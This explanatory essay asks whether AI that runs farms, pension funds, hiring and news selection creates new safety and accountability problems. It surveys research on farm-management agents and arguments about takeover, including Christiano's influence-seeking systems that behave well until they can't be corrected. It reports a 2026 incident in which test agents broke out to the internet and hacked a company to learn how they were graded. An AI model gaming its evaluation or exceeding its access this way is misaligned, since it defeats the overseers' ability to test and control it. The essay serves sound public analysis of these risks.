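# AI that runs farms, pension funds, hiring and news selection, and whether its safety and accountability problems are new

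## What separates narrow automation from AI that runs an institution

Organisations have long handed decisions to machines. Timers water fields, formulas rebalance savings, software sorts job applications, and ranking programs order the stories on a news page. Until recently, each of these did one job that somebody had specified in advance. Since the early 2020s, companies have also sold access to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write, plan and operate other software on instruction. Some organisations have begun to give these models a share of ordinary decisions about what a farm does with its land, how a fund invests retirement savings, who gets a job interview and which news people see.

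People disagree about whether AI that runs an institution raises new safety and accountability problems. Some think capable AI brings kinds of error, opacity and loss of control that earlier automation did not. Others think the problems are familiar, or that they come from the institutions that buy the software. Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. "AI" can mean a formula that scores a loan application or a program that could negotiate the loan, and "runs" can mean anything from offering advice to acting without supervision.

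### Narrow automation, general-purpose AI and agents

Narrow automation is software or machinery that does one bounded task towards a fixed objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives web search ranking, the classification of animal species and chess as examples. Automation can be narrow whether an engineer wrote the rules by hand or the program learned them from data. A bank may compute a credit score from a printed table of points, or with a neural network trained on millions of past loans. Both methods produce one number for one purpose, so the learned score is still narrow even if nobody at the bank can say why a given borrower got 610.

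General-purpose AI is a model, usually a large language model, that people can instruct to do many different tasks without rebuilding it. An AI agent is such a model with a goal and tools, and it chooses and carries out its own steps. Bengio and colleagues describe developers connecting the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and a user stating the goal in ordinary language. The model then plans, acts and plans again, with much less help from people than a chat program needs.

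Narrow and general AI differ by degree, and the distinction does not depend on how dangerous or difficult a task is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies self-driving cars as narrow systems. Bengio and colleagues count some programs that predict the shapes of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to many tasks in biology.

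*AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the practical difference by comparing two kinds of decision program for farm management inside crop simulators, which grow a virtual crop from weather and soil data. One was a conventional neural network with a fixed set of inputs and a fixed list of actions. It cannot run at all if four of its fifteen measurements are removed or its seventeen actions are cut to five. The other was a language model, which can still run after such changes because it reads the available measurements, the permitted actions and the objective from a written prompt. It does not necessarily run well, though. When the researchers trained it on a single simulator, the training mostly hurt its results on the others. The trained model is also a hybrid of narrow and general AI, since it is a small general-purpose model trained specifically for farm management.

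### How much the owner hands over

How capable a system is and how much its owner delegates to it are different things. Engineers have graded delegation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation for cars are another such scale. Four levels are enough to grade delegation in farms, funds, employers and newsrooms.

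| Delegation level | What happens | On a farm |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The system recommends and a person acts | A phone message suggests 12 mm of water; the farmer opens the valve |
| Acts after approval | The system prepares an action and waits for consent | The farmer taps "yes" and the valve opens |
| Acts while a person monitors | The system acts at once; a person watches and can halt it | The valve opens; the farmer follows the log and has an off-switch |
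| Acts alone | The system acts and nobody watches | The valve opens at night and nobody reads the log |

The levels attach to decisions, so one system can advise on the sale of land and act alone on watering.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by what the user does: operate, collaborate, consult, approve or observe. An observer can read activity logs but can control the agent only with an emergency off-switch, which matches the monitored level in the table. Acting alone goes a step further, because nobody reads the logs. The paper's main claim is that developers choose the level of autonomy. A very capable agent may have to ask before each step, while a crude one may run unattended if its task is simple enough. The paper also separates autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. A program that can only call a calculator may run all day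 without supervision, while an agent with many tools may stop repeatedly for feedback.

AI runs an institution when an agent has a broad goal, the tools to pursue it, and one of the two upper levels of delegation over important decisions. Few organisations have gone that far. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on a survey and twenty case studies, found that 68% of deployed agents carry out fewer than ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% carry out fewer than five. In sixteen of the twenty cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent, for example, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. On a strict reading, this is hardly an agent because people chose the steps. It is closer to narrow automation with a language model at each step.

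Usage data support the same conclusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through its public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A breakdown of Anthropic's results by the software vendor Cosmic puts finance and accounting at 4.0%. It also reports that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The data cover only one company's customers, and a programmer can usually undo an edit, so the 0.8% figure is weak evidence about AI that spreads fertiliser or rejects job applicants.

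Large institutions have been cautious too. Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses AI mainly to inform its staff and, as Geo News (2026) reported in March, does not yet let it make investment decisions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

AI already runs some small jobs, though on a much smaller scale than an institution. In Boise, Idaho, the developer Martin DeVido has put Claude in charge of growing tomatoes. He plants the seedlings, and the model uses soil moisture, leaf temperature and a camera to decide how much to water them, according to Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*. The blog post *Claude is growing a tomato plant* describes a cycle of about thirty minutes in which the model reads its sensors and then sets the pump, lamp, heat mat and fan, with no human backup.

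### An irrigation valve and a farm manager

A soil-moisture controller is about as narrow as automation gets, and it usually acts on its own. A probe measures moisture at the root zone. The controller compares the reading with a level that someone programmed at installation for the plant and soil, as the Irrigation Association's *Soil Moisture-based Controllers* explains. If the soil is drier than that level, the valve opens, and it shuts once the soil is wet enough.

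If the farmer replaces the controller with a language model and tells it to "run this farm profitably", the model will need, besides a probe, forecasts and prices, access to the valves, and a way to order supplies and hire labour. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic gave a model similar tools for running a small office shop. It could search the web for products and use simulated email to contact wholesalers and request physical help.

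"Profitably" also has to be defined as a quantity. In the simulations of Gui and colleagues, the default is the yield at the end of the season minus the cost of inputs. This is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of what people want. It leaves out other things the farmer may want, such as good soil in ten years. A moisture threshold is also a proxy, for a healthy crop, but it controls only one valve.

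Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, built a manager of this sort for a simulated wheat season of 241 days. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. Fixed programs report on weather, soil, nutrients and the crop.
2. A language model merges the reports into one picture of the farm.
3. A second model proposes an action, such as a dose of nitrogen.
4. A third model reviews the dose and may raise or lower it.
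5. A fixed check confirms that the action is valid and within limits, and the simulator carries it out.
6. A further model compares the outcome with what the others expected and sends them feedback.

A run took 964 calls to the language model. The results were comparable to a conventional learned controller's under that controller's training conditions, and better when the researchers changed the weather year, location and soil. So a farmer might have reason to want such a manager if the results hold outside a simulator.

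The controller can water too much or too little because the probe has failed, the installer chose a bad threshold, or a storm arrives an hour later. The manager can make the same mistakes and others. Kaushik and colleagues list misdescribed crop conditions, diagnoses of deficiencies that the evidence does not support, and inappropriate treatments. Their safeguards reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. The reviewing model can shrink a dose but cannot cancel it, and the final check tests whether an action is permissible, so a modest dose of nitrogen for a nonexistent deficiency could pass both. If the manager had an email account, it could also make mistakes unrelated to water or nutrients, such as cancelling a contract.

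Narrow automation can still be unreliable. In one set of tests across different crops, Gui and colleagues found that the conventional neural network did worse on average than applying no water or fertiliser.

**Who can inspect it.** Anyone can read the irrigation controller's threshold. Independent certifiers can also test the whole device, since it has one kind of input and two possible outputs. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Soil Moisture-Based Irrigation Controllers* sets out the tests for garden and landscape models that carry the agency's water-saving label. Certifiers check whether the controller switches consistently at its set point, responds when moisture changes and still works after its sensor has frozen and thawed. The AI manager has no threshold to read. It leaves logs and written reasons, which is more than most neural networks offer, but the same model generates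 those reasons, and they may not be what produced the decision. A certifier also can't test every situation that a general instruction might cover.

The farmer can switch off either the irrigation controller or the AI manager. If the controller is off, the only consequence is a dry field. Shutting down the manager is more complicated because the fertiliser is already in the soil, the orders it placed still stand, and somebody has to work out what else was under way.

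Engineers can also stop individual actions, by keeping a narrow device between the model and the valve. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, let a language model propose an amount of water and then apply a ceiling that the model cannot change:

maximum irrigation = max(0, field capacity − water now in the root zone − rain expected to soak in)

Field capacity is the amount of water the soil can hold against drainage. The ceiling prevents overfilling but does not correct a proposal that is too low, so a fixed routine simulates several amounts, including none and a full refill. It picks the one with the fewest predicted violations, breaking ties by lowest cost. On past field data from three US states, the system used about 51% less water than the historical schedule, but these tests did not include controlling a live field. A farmer who only wants to keep the soil at a given moisture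 has little use for a language model. Liu and colleagues call ordinary controllers strong wherever the objective and the physical model are fully specified, and they do not propose to replace them.

### Error, opacity, control and accountability

Complaints about automated decisions tend to treat several distinct failures as one. An error is an output or action that defeats the purpose people had in using the system. A system is opaque when the people affected by its decisions, or those in charge of it, cannot find out why it made them. People have control of a system when they can steer its behaviour, including by adjusting or halting it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it when others have good grounds to demand that, and bear consequences for it.

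A system can be accurate but unaccountable. Suppose a credit score predicts defaults better than any loan officer. The bank tells a rejected applicant that a vendor calculates the score, the vendor says the bank sets the cut-off, and neither has to reconsider. Better predictions would not help this applicant. By contrast, if a farmer sets a controller badly and it floods a neighbour's cellar, the device is easy to understand, the error is obvious, and the neighbour knows whom to sue.

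Opacity has more than one cause. Bengio and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which is whether humans can understand how a model works, from institutional transparency, which is whether an organisation discloses what it knows and does. A one-line hiring rule that an employer keeps secret is easy to interpret but still opaque to the applicant. People can also control a system without understanding it, as when a farmer cuts the power to a model that nobody can explain. Nor does understanding a decision make it reversible, since fully explaining why a model applied nitrogen last week does not remove the nitrogen from the soil.

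### When a problem counts as new

A problem is new in kind if it cannot arise in narrow automation. A familiar problem is worse in degree if it defeats existing safeguards, and unchanged if those safeguards still work.

On the farm, a broken probe that reports dry soil gives both the controller and the language model a false reading. A ceiling like Mímir's would be wrong too if it relied on that reading. A second probe exposes the fault in every case, so the language model doesn't change this problem. Wrong doses are also an old problem, but the language model makes it worse in degree, because a certifier can thoroughly test a two-state device but not a manager that accepts any situation as input. This holds at least until somebody puts fixed limits around the manager.

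The cancelled contract is the harm most likely to be new, since a moisture controller cannot cancel one. But whether a harm seems new depends on how it is described. "The machine did something its owner did not want" is as old as machinery, while enough detail would make any harm seem new. Describing each harm by the safeguard that should have caught it avoids this problem. A limit on the valve cannot catch an email cancelling a contract, but a rule that the farmer must approve every contract change can, provided that the farmer reads each change before approving it and avoids automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts.

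## The view that capable AI brings new problems

A farmer who reads every contract change can stop a model from cancelling the wrong contract. Some AI safety researchers expect checks like this to break down over time, because software is getting better at hitting measurable targets that only roughly match what people want, and because an organisation that checks less can work faster and more cheaply than its rivals. They disagree about which reason matters more, and about whether the AI systems themselves have to go wrong for this to happen.

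### Measurable targets and what people want

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described the problem with targets in *What failure looks like* (2019). People can pursue a goal by trial and error when it is easy to measure over a short time. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano also contrasted reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life.

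The measurable goal in each pair is a proxy objective. Institutions relied on proxies long before AI, and Christiano writes that none of his concerns are novel. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between proxy and purpose because it can try a huge number of strategies.

Searching through more options can widen the gap between a measure and the goal behind it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a police department judges its tactics by how many crimes people report. Most tactics that lower the number do so by preventing crime, but one in a thousand lowers it even further by making crimes harder to report. Staff who try five tactics at random have about a 0.5% chance of trying one of those (1 − 0.999⁵). Software that tests 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%, and it will choose such a tactic if it finds one, because it keeps whatever scores best. The software would then get a better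 result than the staff on the department's measure by suppressing reports, even though nobody asked it to do that.

People can fix the proxy, for instance by surveying victims as well as counting reports. Christiano thinks such fixes will work for a while, but he expects them to become too hard for people to design unaided as automated systems grow more complex. People would then need AI to design the fixes, and another measurable target to judge that AI by. Companies would increasingly meet their profit targets by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. When investors tried to do some good with their profits, their advisers would mislead them into thinking they had succeeded. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time.

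This is an old problem that gets worse in degree, up to the point where people can no longer notice and fix a bad proxy. Christiano compares the early stages to corporate lobbying and to the ordinary difficulty of getting managers to serve owners. That makes his claim hard to test. A ranking program that maximises clicks at readers' expense is weak evidence for it, because crude software does that too. Stronger evidence would have to show that the gap between the proxy and the real goal grows as systems improve, and that repairs fall behind.

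The post also describes a worse possibility, in which some AI systems pursue influence for its own sake. Training keeps whichever programs score well, and a program that sought influence would score well because doing its job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Such systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. His argument about proxies does not depend on this possibility.

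In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why either process might be hard to reverse. If people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way of getting it done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed going back.

### Companies that trade without people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch paid more attention to competition between the organisations that use AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagined a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another. It develops as follows:

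1. Software companies sell a tool that analyses a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff, and before long it replaces many managers, including some chief executives.
2. Firms that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
3. The most automated firms, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other. Together they need nothing from companies outside the web.
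4. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts cannot help much, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and the goods are cheap and plentiful.
6. People eventually agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, but by then they depend on them too heavily to stop them. The companies go on to deplete things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

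Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules pull ahead and the strict ones have to relax theirs or lose significance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though people swap places at the front and back, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins.

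If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because a competitor's would take its place. He therefore favors reducing the pressure to compete and finding ways for firms to cooperate, as well as making each system safe.

The story is less clear about why the companies keep producing things that their owners no longer want. Critch writes that each company's objective is loosely to maximise production, while its software actually follows an opaque set of parameters tuned in the early days of the boom. The software could simply be faulty, in which case the remedy is better software, but software that follows its owners' instructions might lead to the same result. Suppose an AI chief executive consults its board every week. A rival drops its own weekly meeting and closes deals sooner, so the board tells its AI to check in monthly, then yearly. The AI obeys,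 and with each change it makes more choices that the board would have made differently. All the boards might prefer the weekly meeting, but any board that went back to it alone would fall behind its rivals. The farmer's rule about approving contracts could disappear in the same way if neighbouring farms sign their contracts overnight.

Critch's stories show how such an outcome could happen. Its likelihood depends on how much of an advantage real firms would gain by consulting people less, which cannot be estimated from the stories.

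### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from companies to culture and government. Their case for a slow loss of human influence comes down to five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
2. AI can increasingly do this work and thinking, which would remove the need.
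3. Competition rewards the companies and governments that replace people.
4. The economy, culture and the state weaken one another's safeguards, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.
5. People could therefore lose influence over all three, perhaps permanently, without any AI seeking power.

The first step depends on distinguishing two ways institutions come to serve people. Explicit control is what people do to steer an institution, such as voting or refusing to buy from it. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's dependence on people, and it works even when nobody is trying to steer. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, coffee farmers, shippers and baristas mostly act out of self-interest, yet people can reliably buy a cup because they have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work.

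| | Explicit control | Implicit alignment | How AI could weaken them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Choosing what to buy, boycotts, strikes | Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers | AI does the work, so strikes lose their force and people have less to spend |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, content moderation | Ideas need people to spread them, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI produces, selects and passes on content, some of it to other AI |
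| State | Voting, public consultation | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders | Taxes on AI profits fund the state, and AI does much of the policing and administration |

Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more than explicit control, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, summarized the idea as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" on the podcast 80,000 Hours.

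Part of the evidence in *Gradual Disempowerment* is economic. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and the paper reports that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. These figures show that the economy depends on people, but not that it serves them because of that dependence. The political evidence bears more directly on that point. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and Kulveit told CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that such states tend to be authoritarian. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments had to invest in education, which *Gradual Disempowerment* lists among the forces that led to democracy two generations later.

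Competition can push employers to replace people even when they would rather keep them. CBS News gives the example of a company that makes hammers, whose owner likes the staff. A competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and for less money, and most customers just want the cheapest hammer, so the owner has to replace the staff or close. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can copy a trained model but not an experienced worker. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people, but have few equivalent costs for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes AI more necessary.

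People may lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, they could outcompete people working without AI while humans still appear to be in charge.

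The claim that institutions weaken one another's safeguards is less obvious, since governments are supposed to regulate markets and voters are supposed to check governments. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government needs its citizens' taxes less, while the citizens depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Giving voters more power would shift it again, to public opinion, which AI may also be shaping. Meanwhile, companies that grow rich from automation can spend money on politics and persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

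Duvenaud told the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that people could lose control even if every AI obeyed its operator and deceived no one. Wiblin objected that the owners of AI would still receive its profits and could be richer than ever. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He expects ordinary people to live well, perhaps for a long time, but sees a danger later, when land or energy becomes scarce and keeping it for human use starts to look wasteful. He calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and accepts that people might keep a small share forever.

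Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but have less and less say in where the economy, culture and government are heading. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. The five steps lead more directly to the relative kind, because the absolute kind also requires that property rights and public support fail to protect people. The steps are also disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism behind such gradual scenarios.

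### Four claimed differences from narrow automation

Looms and calculators also replaced workers, but institutions still needed people. Anyone who expects capable AI to have a different result has to explain how it differs from narrow automation. Supporters of this view cite four differences: its goals are open-ended, one model is used in many sectors, it replaces judgement as well as labour, and it improves rapidly.

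An agent with an open-ended goal chooses its own means. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, gives the example of a driverless taxi. Passengers cannot specify every action the taxi takes, and it has to avoid accidents too quickly to consult anyone. The freedom that makes it useful therefore also reduces human control over it. An AI farm manager can take more kinds of action than a taxi, which can only drive, so it might reach its goal in ways its owner never thought to forbid.

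This difference would matter less if organisations got most of the benefit of AI from agents that follow short sequences of steps set by people. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports a survey and case studies in which most deployed agents worked roughly like that. If that remained true once models were much more capable, it would count against the view. A record of accidents in which spending caps and approval rules could have prevented nearly all the harm would also count against it.

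A mistake can spread further when many sectors use the same model. A fault in an irrigation controller can affect every farm that bought it, but not a pension fund. A general-purpose model may serve farms, funds, employers and newsrooms, so a single flaw could affect all of them. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that when agents sharing a model all make the same error, their agreement can look like confirmation. The worry would be much weaker if organisations using the same model, each with its own data and instructions, made mistakes no more alike than those of organisations using different models.

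Of the differences between AI and earlier machines, Kulveit and colleagues put the most weight on AI's ability to replace human judgement. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI increasingly does those parts too. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to more complex ones, but AI might take over those as well.

In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik describes giving up his belief that judgement, taste and values would remain matters for people. He asked a chatbot to advise the US president's economic advisers on a shortage of home care workers. Its memo covered federal grants, Medicaid pay and a visa programme, with costs, and outlined a political strategy he had not requested. This is one economist's impression, and a memo is only advice. But choosing which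 options to include is a kind of judgement, and the person who signs the memo may never learn what was left out.

People would still have a role if they moved into new jobs with real authority, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. If these stayed steady while AI became more capable and widespread, that would be evidence against their view. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, would also track how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide (*Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Homeland Security Newswire). A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean either that the advice is good or that people have stopped paying attention.

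A more direct way to test whether delegation is hard to reverse is to try doing without the AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise. An employer could switch off its hiring system for a month and see whether staff can still choose sensibly among applicants. If many organisations passed such a test after years of heavy use, the claim that delegation is hard to reverse would look weak.

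Rapid improvement gives institutions less time to adjust. Societies took decades to learn about mass spam, social media addiction and online radicalisation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce subtler versions of these faster than people can learn to recognise them, and expect regulators to fall behind. Christiano thought the problems would be worse if progress was fast, but he was still worried even if the world had several years to prepare.

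*Gradual Disempowerment* is explicitly about what small, steady advances in AI could do, so its argument does not require rapid progress. If progress levelled off, people would have longer to respond, but competition could keep pushing employers to replace them with existing AI that was good enough to do their jobs. It would be stronger evidence against the view if regulators, auditors and employers repeatedly updated their checks before each more capable generation of AI came into wide use, and if companies that kept those checks stayed competitive with companies that dropped them.

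## The view that these are old problems of automation and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect regulators, auditors and employers to keep up with AI well enough, for reasons they give in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The economist Maximilian Kasy also sees the problems as old, but he traces them to who decides what a system should maximise and how little say the people it affects have in that choice. An audit that reassured Narayanan and Kapoor might not address Kasy's complaint.

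People who hold either view can point to three scandals, in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, in which fairly simple software helped ruin people's lives.

### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform work. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic new laws or a scientific breakthrough.

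They also argue that AI's effects arrive slowly, because a new model changes nothing at a hospital or on a farm until somebody builds a product from it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. For example, factory owners gained little efficiency from electric power until they had redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took nearly 40 years from Edison's first power station.

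Important decisions about individuals may change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make such decisions, including predictions of crime and child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test scores partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

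If adoption is slow, organisations can learn from small mistakes before they delegate anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything bigger. Their argument assumes that behaviour on small jobs predicts behaviour on large ones. The influence-seeking systems that Christiano worried about would behave well on small jobs so that people would trust them with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with AI's help.

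They would also extend controls that engineers already use. The table applies some of these to the AI farm manager, with invented examples.

| Control | How it works | On the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Somebody tests the system before use and at intervals | An agronomist compares last season's doses with soil samples |
| Monitoring | A person gets an alert when behaviour looks unusual | The farmer gets a text if an order is three times the normal size |
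| Fail-safe | A malfunction puts the system into a safe state | If the model stops responding, the valves go back to a timer |
| Circuit breaker | Crossing a threshold stops everything | Spending above a daily limit halts all orders |
| Least privilege | The system can reach only what its job requires | The manager can read contracts but cannot email suppliers |
| Reversibility | People can undo an action | Each order waits 24 hours before it goes out |

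Stock exchanges tightened their circuit breakers after automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor have much more faith in circuit breakers than in requiring a person to approve every action, such as each change to a contract. They expect the person to start approving actions without checking them, or the organisation to lose out to a less careful rival.

That second worry is close to Critch's argument about competition, but Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can deal with it. They note that races to cut corners on safety have been common, as in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies in these industries could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, and the races ended when regulators made the companies bear it.

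Carelessness can also be bad for business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo did well. But this is a small sample, and it is usually easy to tell when a car has caused a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. Companies competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendations, researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds caused, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

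If a farm manager applies too much nitrogen, somebody can measure it in a stream and sue. But there may never be an accident to investigate if thousands of organisations each consult people slightly less every year. Audits and liability therefore suit the first problem better than the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI without relying on it to have the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

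In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* the following May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) separated two arguments that readers had treated as one. They expect jobs to change gradually because organisations adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Against misuse, they relied on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They opposed attempts to keep powerful models out of circulation, partly because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

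In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the framework still held, "unless and until" something like self-improving AI broke the pattern. His talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), included new evidence from his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

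Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. An agent that is right 70% of the time might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. An employer can give the first kind of agent the tasks it does well, but nobody knows which of the second kind's results to trust. Narayanan's team also measured whether agents kept working despite small changes in their surroundings, detected their own failures, and failed in ways that people could repair.

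He concluded that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running automatically. AI that runs an institution in the strict sense would need all three. A fund or employer that delegated important decisions to a general-purpose agent for several years, with no more serious mistakes than its competitors made, would be a counterexample to his claim.

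A series of incidents at AI companies in 2026 cast more doubt on the claim that AI is easy to control. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) sought a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. They wrote that the incidents had intensified concerns about AI safety, and that safety researchers largely saw them as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

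Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed such failures on faulty test environments, which security standards several years old could have prevented. Those standards may be the right remedy, but the behaviour was new, since a conventional irrigation controller in a badly sealed test would not have attacked another company. The failures occurred in tests inside AI companies, so they provide little evidence of how quickly farms or pension funds will hand over decisions to AI.

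### Who chooses the objective

Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, is most concerned with systems that work as intended. He defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward. Christiano worried that the measure might differ from what people want. Kasy points out that people want different things, so even a system that maximises a perfect measure of one person's aim will leave some others worse off.

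Hiring is one of his examples. An employer's system might choose a rule h to maximise

E[h(X) · (Y − c)]

where X is what the employer knows about an applicant, h(X) is 1 if the applicant gets the job and 0 otherwise, Y is the applicant's productivity and c is the wage. E means the average over applicants. The best rule is to hire anyone whose predicted productivity is at least as high as the wage. Nothing in the formula counts what a rejected applicant loses.

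To judge such a system for society as a whole, Kasy adds up its effects on everyone:

change in social welfare = Σ (weight on person i × change in person i's welfare)

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that saves each of 1,000 taxpayers €10 and wrongly costs one family €6,000. If every euro counts equally, society gains €4,000. If a euro lost by the family counts twice as much as one saved by a taxpayer, society loses €2,000. Improving the software cannot settle which weights are right. Kasy adds that people can work backwards from a policy to the weights that would justify it, and so see whose interests the decision-makers put first.

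He makes a related criticism of common tests for discrimination. One test checks whether the people an employer hires from two groups are equally productive on average. An employer that could predict perfectly who would succeed, and hired only those people, would pass however unequal the result. The test measures departures from the employer's objective, so it cannot show that the objective itself is unjust.

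Kasy does not expect companies to solve this voluntarily, because they mainly pursue profit. He wants the people a system affects to control its objective and what he calls the means of prediction, which include the data and computing power behind it. National elections would be only one means of control, since workers can also strike, journalists can expose harm, and courts and regulators can impose penalties.

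His argument applies to a printed points table as well as a neural network, so it does not depend on AI being new. It applies less well to a language model, because the owner may instruct the model in ordinary words without ever choosing a number to maximise. But somebody still writes those instructions, and applicants and benefit claimants rarely have a say in them.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, a government scheme known as Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as that person's income for every fortnight.

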